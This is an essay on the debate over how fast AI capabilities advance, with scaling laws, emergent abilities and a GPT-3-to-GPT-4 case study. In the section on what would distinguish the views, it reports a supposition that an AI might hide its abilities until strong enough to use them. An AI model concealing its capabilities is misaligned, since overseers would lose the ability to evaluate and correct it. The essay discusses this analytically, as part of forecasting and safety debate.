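Yudkowsky welcomed this work but thought that many steps of the argument needed spelling out. According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he found it hard to tell which parts were evidence about how research effort turns into results. Other parts seemed to him only to class AI with ordinary technologies and then put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who thought it different.

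Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denied that his view depended on any one system learning in sudden jumps. He said that different teams build AI in different ways and that some designs improve very steeply when they first begin to work, as Google's search engine did when it went from not working to working a little. His example was AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind had taken apart and rebuilt the design of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, rather than just training it for longer. AlphaZero learned much faster as a result. Soares thought a future system might one day surpass all of human knowledge in an afternoon.

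Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one. She didn't see why a sudden improvement during training would matter if it didn't leave the new system far ahead of its predecessor. This is close to Christiano's test. Soares did expect some new designs to end up far ahead, so the narrower dispute with him was over whether a weak version of such a design would be in use first.

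The fuller reply took years. In the 2019 discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, one participant said that Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues had been silent because they had other priorities and their views had many parts to explain, not because they agreed with Christiano.

Human evolution was Yudkowsky's main evidence for steep curves. By Astral Codex Ten's account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the later increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities remained available. He argued that AI companies will be looking for useful abilities all the time and should find such gains early. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution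 is still evidence about what is possible, because a fairly small change to a brain produced very general ability. Christiano's answer seems to be a good reason not to treat evolution as a forecast for AI, but it doesn't rule out that a similarly small change could produce very general ability in AI systems.

### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky's central objection was that having most of a technology need not bring a similar share of its effects. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An almost-critical nuclear reactor preceded the first critical one, but only by about an hour. He argued that even if dangerous AI has a precursor, it might likewise give people very little warning.

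Christiano expected the precursor to come years earlier. He argued that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have transformed the world. He thought a new kind of AI would first appear somewhat before it was very important, and would become more important as people improved it.

AlphaGo was the hardest case for him, because it had broken the trend in computer Go. He estimated the jump at a few years of progress and attributed it to investment, since individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took over. He argued that an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars would have picked up the easy gains. This is plausible, but it depends on how the field is defined. Few people were working on computer Go, but DeepMind applied methods from neural network research, where many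 people were working.

Even on the gradualist account, a sudden rise in spending could produce a sudden rise in capability. Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from a cumulative $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He was also far from certain of the gradualist account, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

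Smooth progress would not necessarily leave much time either. Christiano described a world in which AI's rate of progress doubles after a year, again after six months and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years.

### What would have told the views apart

Christiano's economic definition would settle the argument too late to be useful. Yudkowsky also rejected economic output as a measure, because regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until a much more powerful system no longer needed permission. He thought AI might destroy the world before most people could buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to use them. In either case, output could stay on trend until very late, even if the technology had advanced steadily.

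Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find an earlier test in Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano expected its value to rise quickly to something below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Both saw that revenue was an imperfect measure, since programmers might be slow to adopt a much better tool and competition could hold down its price. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, but he also expected customers to see steps, whose size would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model.

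A clearer test would have been whether any heavily funded kind of AI produced a system far better than anything that anyone could have trained six months before. Several such cases would have counted strongly against Christiano's view, but their absence would have counted only weakly against Yudkowsky's, which allowed early jumps without requiring them. Christiano fairly complained about this asymmetry, since someone who makes no advance prediction can't claim much credit when a surprise occurs.

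Early in 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano found a question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky thought it slightly more likely than Christiano did that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because the forecasts were close, the result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, and it concerns the speed of progress more than the gap between one system and the next.

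Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on what to measure. Yudkowsky objected that smooth trends don't show when particular abilities will appear, and he later repeated the objection about OpenAI's loss figures. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about any measure Yudkowsky chose, including jobs done or money earned. But in his reply about evolution, Christiano had argued that progress is smooth in whatever a process optimises and can be abrupt in everything else. Pre-training optimises the prediction of text, so by that argument a particular ability, such as arithmetic or programming, could appear abruptly while the loss fell smoothly.

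## From GPT-2 to GPT-3: smooth loss, sudden abilities

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, was an early large test of whether abilities can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. OpenAI kept nearly the same design as GPT-2, its 2019 model, and made everything bigger. The loss fell about as far as a simple formula had predicted, but there was no formula for predicting which tasks the new model could do.

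### A model a hundred times larger

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models for comparison. The closest in size to GPT-2 had 1.3 billion parameters and took about 130 times less compute than GPT-3. If GPT-2 used a similar amount of compute to that smaller model, OpenAI increased its training compute 130-fold in about 15 months. At the trend rate of 4.5 times a year, that increase would have taken 3.2 years, so OpenAI was about two years ahead of trend relative to its own previous model. The increase was smaller for the field as a whole, because Google's T5-11B had already used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute in 2019.

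The most important new ability was learning a task from the prompt. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could write a handful of solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning, and they typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples.

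GPT-2 could do a little of this, but badly. It answered 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions test, compared with 14.6% for GPT-3 without examples and 29.9% with them. Examples also helped more as models grew. In one invented task, the model had to recover a word with a random symbol or space inserted between its letters. GPT-3 managed this 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% with 100 examples. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reached only 4% with the examples.

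Scores with examples in the prompt show how differently tasks responded to scale:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Removing symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 32% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 42% | 9% | 7% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 52% | 12% | 11% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 58% | 56% | 27% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 71% | 100% | 67% |

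Trivia scores rose steadily with model size, which is consistent with larger models storing more facts. Addition accuracy hardly improved until 6.7 billion parameters, then rose from 12% to 56% when compute roughly doubled. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their tests and found only 17. GPT-3 also made errors such as not carrying a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

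### Scaling laws

The formula behind OpenAI's confidence came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell as a power of compute. If a developer chooses the model's size well for its budget, the loss is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and the tokenizer. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. A 130-fold increase lowers it by about 22%. GPT-3 extended the trend by two more factors of ten, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it.

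This formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used one with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal model would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

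Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, fitted this to more than 400 training runs, but their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is

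1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

The best use of ten times the compute is to make the model and the data each a little over three times larger, which gives

1.817 + 0.054 + 0.050 = 1.921

A training run ten times larger therefore removes a third of the loss that training can remove, but total loss falls by only 0.053, or less than 3%. Kaplan's formula gives a much larger percentage drop because it doesn't include a minimum loss that training can't remove.

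The two groups also disagreed about how to use a larger compute budget. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate. Kaplan's group had used the same learning rate schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had fallen to its final level, which made short training runs seem less effective than they were.

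To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did clearly better on most tests. A developer could therefore train a considerably more capable model without using more compute, by changing the balance between model size and training text.

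Developers rely on these formulas because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. For example, a bug in Brown and colleagues' filter let some test material into GPT-3's training data, and they left it there because retraining the model would have cost too much.

### How a small fall in loss can produce a sharp change

Suppose a task takes 30 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p³⁰. A model that is right 90% of the time per step succeeds on about 4% of attempts (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). At 97% per step, it succeeds on about 40%. Raising per-step accuracy by seven percentage points makes the model more than nine times as likely to complete the task.

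The same calculation works with loss. The negative logarithm of 0.9 is 0.105 and that of 0.97 is 0.030, so the loss per step falls by 0.075. Over 30 steps this adds up to about 2.25, which multiplies the chance of getting every step right by *e* to the power 2.25, or about 9.5. If a tenfold run lowered the loss on every token of a 30-token answer by 0.053, the chance of a perfect answer would rise nearly fivefold.

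On real tasks, a model that checks its work can recover from a slip, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, while an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step. The loss that developers forecast is also an average over all kinds of text. Most of that text has nothing to do with addition, so the loss on sums could fall steeply, or not at all, without visibly changing the average.

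### Emergent abilities and the metric objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. The paper lists dozens of examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

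The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers emerged at about 2 × 10²² FLOP in GPT-3's family of models but at 10²³ FLOP in Google's LaMDA. Better data or training methods can also bring an ability to smaller models. One team found that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 68 billion. Another team soon got similar behaviour from much smaller models of a different design.

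Perhaps the most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design, which processes text only from left to right, was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides of a word. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design but used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and it did better than chance. More compute was enough to overcome a failure that experts had plausibly attributed to the model's design.

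In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden rises came from researchers' choice of metric. If a test accepts only exact answers, a sum with four of five digits right scores zero, the same as nonsense. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers used metrics that gave partial credit, they found that larger models got steadily more digits right. The 30-step task works the same way.

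Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that the loss on six of their emergent tasks was improving even in small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also rose abruptly on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

A threshold can produce a sudden jump in those tasks too. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length work on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a score changes smoothly with scale but a test records only whether the score exceeds a pass mark. For example, a model might slowly shift probability from a wrong option to the right one, but its answer changes only when the right one becomes more probable.

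*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a test of whether sudden jumps come only from the thresholds in accuracy scoring. If they did, measuring the probabilities directly would make the jumps disappear. The researchers scored checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct option, and by the squared error of all the probabilities. All three measures began to improve markedly only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This is better evidence for real thresholds in ability than a graph of accuracy alone.

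Thresholds can also come from a network's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, can solve only if they have a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not help a network with too few layers. It is unclear how many practical tasks resemble this one.

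The metric objection seems largely right about arithmetic and other tasks with long, exact answers, but weaker for multiple-choice exams. It is less reassuring for safety than the word "mirage" suggests, because the all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters. An attacker, for example, gets little from a break-in program that is 90% correct. The objection does suggest that evaluators can get early warning by measuring progress on the parts of a dangerous task before any model can complete the whole.

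### Predicting scores from compute or loss

At the end of 2023, Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* noted that researchers did not know how to predict where a sharp rise would occur. Later work has made some kinds of forecast fairly reliable.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve under which 98% of the post-trained models should fall:

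q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise (not the loss), and a and b set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

They then fitted curves to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low. Scores were less regular for base models than for post-trained ones, and a base model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less.

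These results are useful to a developer planning an ordinary model, but they don't settle what a much larger run will produce. Zhang and colleagues checked their forecasts only at amounts of compute that earlier models had covered. A developer training a model ten times larger than any before it has no earlier models at that scale to go by.

Even loss is harder to predict for runs much larger than those used to fit the trend. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of the Hoffmann formula on the original DeepMind runs. The formula described the data well when fitted to runs of all sizes. But when the researchers fitted it only to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute of any in the fit, the predictions were poor, and they got worse as the difference in compute grew. GPT-3's close match to Kaplan's trend was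 therefore encouraging, but developers can't count on such a match every time.

### What wide spacing hides

Suppose a company trains five models in turn, with per-step success rates of 80%, 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%. On the 30-step task they score 0.1%, 4%, 21%, 40% and 74%, so anyone following the series can anticipate the ability. If the company trains only the first and the fourth, the score goes from 0.1% to 40% in a single release. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about curves of the form xⁿ, which can look like sudden emergence when researchers have only a few widely spaced points.

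In OpenAI's tests, the 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions and GPT-3 solved 80%. Brown and colleagues noted a significant jump in arithmetic between the two models, but GPT-3 had used almost 14 times as much compute and they had trained no models in between. Those two results can't show whether the ability appeared gradually or all at once.

Filling in the lower part of such a curve takes relatively little compute. The seven smaller models together took about 14% as much as GPT-3, and developers can use small runs to forecast a large one, as OpenAI later did for GPT-4. Filling the last gap takes more. A model halfway between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 on a logarithmic scale would have needed about 27% of GPT-3's compute, nearly twice as much as the seven smaller models combined. Checkpoints from the main run can substitute for such a model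 and require less additional compute, but they come only after the company has committed to the run, and outsiders rarely see them.

More points also help only with abilities that somebody thinks to test. Wei and colleagues' list includes solving problems by writing out the intermediate steps. GPT-3 could do this without being shown any examples, but researchers did not report it until 2022, two years after OpenAI presented the model.

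## From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

GPT-4 is the model most people have in mind when they speak of AI advancing by a generation. Outsiders could compare it with GPT-3.5 on dozens of tests. OpenAI also forecast part of its performance, so the case shows how much a developer can know about a large model before training it.

### From training to release

GPT-3.5 was a series of models that OpenAI trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022). OpenAI sold programmers access to early versions from March 2022. When it announced GPT-4, the company called GPT-3.5 a first "test run" of training software it had rebuilt over two years.

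OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days, so it probably began around May. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had made by further training a GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI wrote at the time that the GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, but some people had already used it without knowing, because Microsoft had put an early version into its Bing search engine in February.

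Most of the public therefore encountered the two models three and a half months apart, although OpenAI had finished training them roughly half a year apart. The millions of people astonished by ChatGPT that winter were using the older model while OpenAI tested a much stronger one.

### How much compute the two models took

OpenAI has never published either figure. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, about 67 times as much as GPT-3. Estimates like this depend on leaks. In 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and had got about a third of that speed out of them. Over 95 days of 86,400 seconds each, that comes to

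25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The real figure could be quite different. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" entry, a label that allows for an error of up to 31-fold in either direction. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so the compute may be known more precisely than that. If the real figure were 31 times lower, GPT-4 would have taken only about twice as much compute as GPT-3, which is hard to believe given how much better it is.

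A partial cross-check comes from the start-up Inflection, which said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, as its predecessor did, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. But Inflection may have based its figure on the same leaks as other estimates.

Less is known about GPT-3.5. A commonly quoted figure for its training compute is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is almost exactly the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between GPT-3 and the estimate for GPT-4, so it is best treated as a guess that GPT-3.5 was about halfway. If it's right, OpenAI increased its training compute about eightfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and about eightfold again from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

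### What improved and what didn't

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams written for people and on standard AI benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, HumanEval, is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213, about 10th percentile | 298, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
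| GRE quantitative, for graduate admission | 147, about 25th percentile | 163, about 80th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GRE writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Codeforces programming contest rating | 260, below 5th percentile | 392, below 5th percentile |

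Some of the exam questions had appeared in the training data. OpenAI ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

The gains were very uneven. GPT-3.5 got the lowest mark in calculus and GPT-4 got a good pass, but GPT-4 did slightly worse on a mathematics contest for pupils of 16 and under. Its GRE essays were no better. GPT-4 was little better at contest programming, where both models ranked near the bottom, but it was considerably better at writing short, ordinary functions.

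In everyday use the difference was smaller than the exam results suggest. OpenAI had human raters compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and the company's service for programmers, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer about 70% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement said that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation and appeared once a task was complex enough, which fits the earlier arithmetic of the 30-step task.

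### The bar exam percentile

The bar exam result received the most attention and is the most disputed figure in the table. American states use the exam to license lawyers, and it combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks.

Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, traced the 90th percentile to score conversions from Illinois exams held in February. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below the general population of candidates. Using a July exam instead, Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. The estimates fall further as the comparison group gets stronger:

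| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays had been graded, so the total of 298 is also less certain. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion about its percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

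Martínez seems to be right that the 90th percentile is a misleading measure of how GPT-4 compares with new lawyers, but most of the jump from GPT-3.5 remains. GPT-3.5's 10th percentile came from the same kind of conversion, and it could only fall in a comparison with stronger candidates. If GPT-4 belongs at the 62nd percentile and GPT-3.5 at or below the 10th, the gap is still more than 50 percentile points. States set their bar exam pass marks at about 260 to 280 points, so GPT-3.5 would have failed in every state and GPT-4 would have passed in every state, if its essay grades are roughly right.

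Percentiles also exaggerate the change in what the model could do, because human scores are bunched together. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 got about half the multiple-choice questions right, about 17 percentage points below human candidates. Guessing would have got a quarter right. GPT-4 later got about 76%, compared with a human average of 68%. This improvement of 26 percentage points was enough to put the model ahead of most test takers.

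There had been signs that this was close. In the 2022 tests, GPT-3.5 ranked its answers, and the right one was among its first two choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For many of the questions it got wrong, a small change in the ranking would have corrected its answer. The paper predicted that a language model would pass the multiple-choice part in the near future. It came out in December 2022, four months after GPT-4 was finished.

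### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI's own forecasts started from small training runs. To predict GPT-4's final loss, its researchers trained a series of much smaller models by the same method and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is a floor like the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. None of the small runs used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate, that limit is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI had spent on the 1.3-billion-parameter model it trained alongside GPT-3. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any results from it, and it was very accurate. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own program code, which they had kept out of the training data.

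They also predicted part of the HumanEval score, this time from runs with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model can try each programming problem many times, and the share of attempts that work is its pass rate. The researchers found that the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

In an invented example, the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.7. After three such increases, it is 0.69 and the typical pass rate is 50%. A developer with enough small models can therefore estimate the score beforehand.

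The method only works for problems that small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close, and reported that the forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This limitation matters for safety because the method can't forecast abilities that smaller models lack entirely, and a dangerous new ability would be one of these.

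Some of GPT-4's results reversed the trend in earlier models. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model reads about a bet, including the odds and the outcome, and has to say whether taking it was a good decision. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by how it turned out. GPT-4 did better, although extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

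OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from training runs 10,000 times smaller, but its report contains no advance forecast for the bar exam or for any dangerous ability. The company learned about those only by testing the model. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside specialists, eventually more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-4 posed a greater risk than previous models in finding websites that sold illegal goods and in planning attacks. In cybersecurity it was not vastly better than earlier models.

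Outsiders had a harder time predicting even GPT-4's training compute and release date. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reviews a forecast that the model would be trained with 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP and released around the middle of 2023. GPT-4 came out a few months earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used nearly four times as much compute.

### Pre-training and post-training

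OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards a model for giving answers people prefer. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. This suggests that nearly all of its exam ability came from pre-training.

The result doesn't hold for everything GPT-4 did. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model, which only has to continue the text with the right letter. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after post-training. By OpenAI's internal measures, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding things to a text it was given. OpenAI had used data from ChatGPT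 and other earlier models to reduce these errors.

Post-training also made the model usable. OpenAI left the base model out of its safety comparison because the outside specialists found it hard to draw revealing behaviour from it, and instead compared an early version trained to follow instructions with the released one. So pre-training seems to account for most of the gain in knowledge and problem-solving, while post-training accounts for much of the gain in reliability, which the headline exam scores hardly measured.

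### How GPT-3.5 divided the distance from GPT-3

The public would have seen a much larger step if OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70%, and GPT-4 scored 86%, so about three-fifths of the improvement came with GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, where GPT-3 solved no problems, more than two-thirds of the improvement came with GPT-3.5. Scale explains only part of GPT-3.5's gains, since OpenAI also trained it on far more program code than GPT-3.

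GPT-3.5 accounts for a smaller share of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a measure with no maximum score. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists a time horizon of 5 minutes 22 seconds for GPT-4 and calculates that this was 36 times GPT-3's, which works out at about nine seconds. METR put GPT-3.5 at about 36 seconds. The time horizon therefore grew about fourfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and about ninefold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 covered about two-fifths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. The shortest horizons are rough estimates, and METR had to use later versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

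Most people also missed the earlier steps, because few apart from programmers had tried GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already improved it at least once by then. GPT-4 was therefore their second shock in one winter, while programmers who had followed the series since 2020 saw it as the latest of several improvements.

### Jump or on-trend step

AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity can also be applied to GPT-4, with months as the unit. The trend for compute is the 4.5-fold yearly growth used earlier, and the trend for time horizons is a doubling about every seven months, as METR found in 2025. Before GPT-4, the largest disclosed training run was for Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

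| Comparison | Gain | Months needed at trend | Months that passed | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, from GPT-3 | 67× | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Compute, from PaLM | 8× | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Time horizon, from GPT-3 | 36× | 36 | 34 | 2 to 3 |
| Time horizon, from GPT-3.5 | 9× | 22 | 12 | 10 |

Much of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was catching up, because GPT-3.5 had arrived seven or eight months behind the trend set by GPT-3. This helps explain why the last row looks like an above-trend jump of most of a year. Epoch AI also judges the 36-fold gain consistent with the long-term trend, but that trend was partly fitted to these same models, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.

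The compute rows are only as reliable as Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If the true figure is three times higher or lower, the scores shift by about nine months. The data are precise enough to rule out a jump of a decade, but not to distinguish a model that arrived exactly on time from one that arrived half a year early.

The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 appears larger when measured by loss. OpenAI's figures, as published by Pachocki, fall from about 0.99 to 0.91. At the rate of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain fitted to the period from 2022 to early 2026, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. But AI Impacts compares a new record with the trend before it, and OpenAI's series begins with GPT-3.5, so it has no earlier trend to compare with GPT-4. The fitted rate mostly describes the years after GPT-4, so it is better evidence of how little the loss improved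 afterwards than of how surprising GPT-4 was at the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, since GPT-4 ranked first among only five models it tracked at the time. GPT-4 scores 122, while Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* lists 117 for a November 2023 version of GPT-4's predecessor, with a 90% confidence interval of 106 to 122, so the index can't show how large the step was.

GPT-4 is therefore best described as a large, roughly on-trend step, perhaps a few months early. It did not immediately speed up progress. If it had, better models should have followed at shorter intervals, but for about a year no model was clearly better.

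### Seven months of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it. The delay probably did little to increase the jump in exam ability, because post-training added almost nothing to the base model's exam scores. It let OpenAI release a more reliable and cautious model. It also gave the company time to improve GPT-3.5 and release ChatGPT, so the gap between the old model and the new one was smaller than it would have been in August 2022.

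On AI Impacts' measure, waiting makes a step less discontinuous. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as training ended, every score in the table would be seven months higher. (GPT-3 and PaLM had delays of their own, so a comparison of training dates alone would raise the scores by less.)

The delay widened the gap between what OpenAI knew and what everyone else knew. Teachers, regulators and rival companies spent the winter adjusting to ChatGPT, but their plans were already out of date because GPT-4 existed. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race.

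### How soon rivals caught up

GPT-4 had few close competitors during its year at the top of Epoch AI's index. Google made Gemini 1.0 Ultra available in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively, both within a factor of about 2.5 of its estimate for GPT-4.

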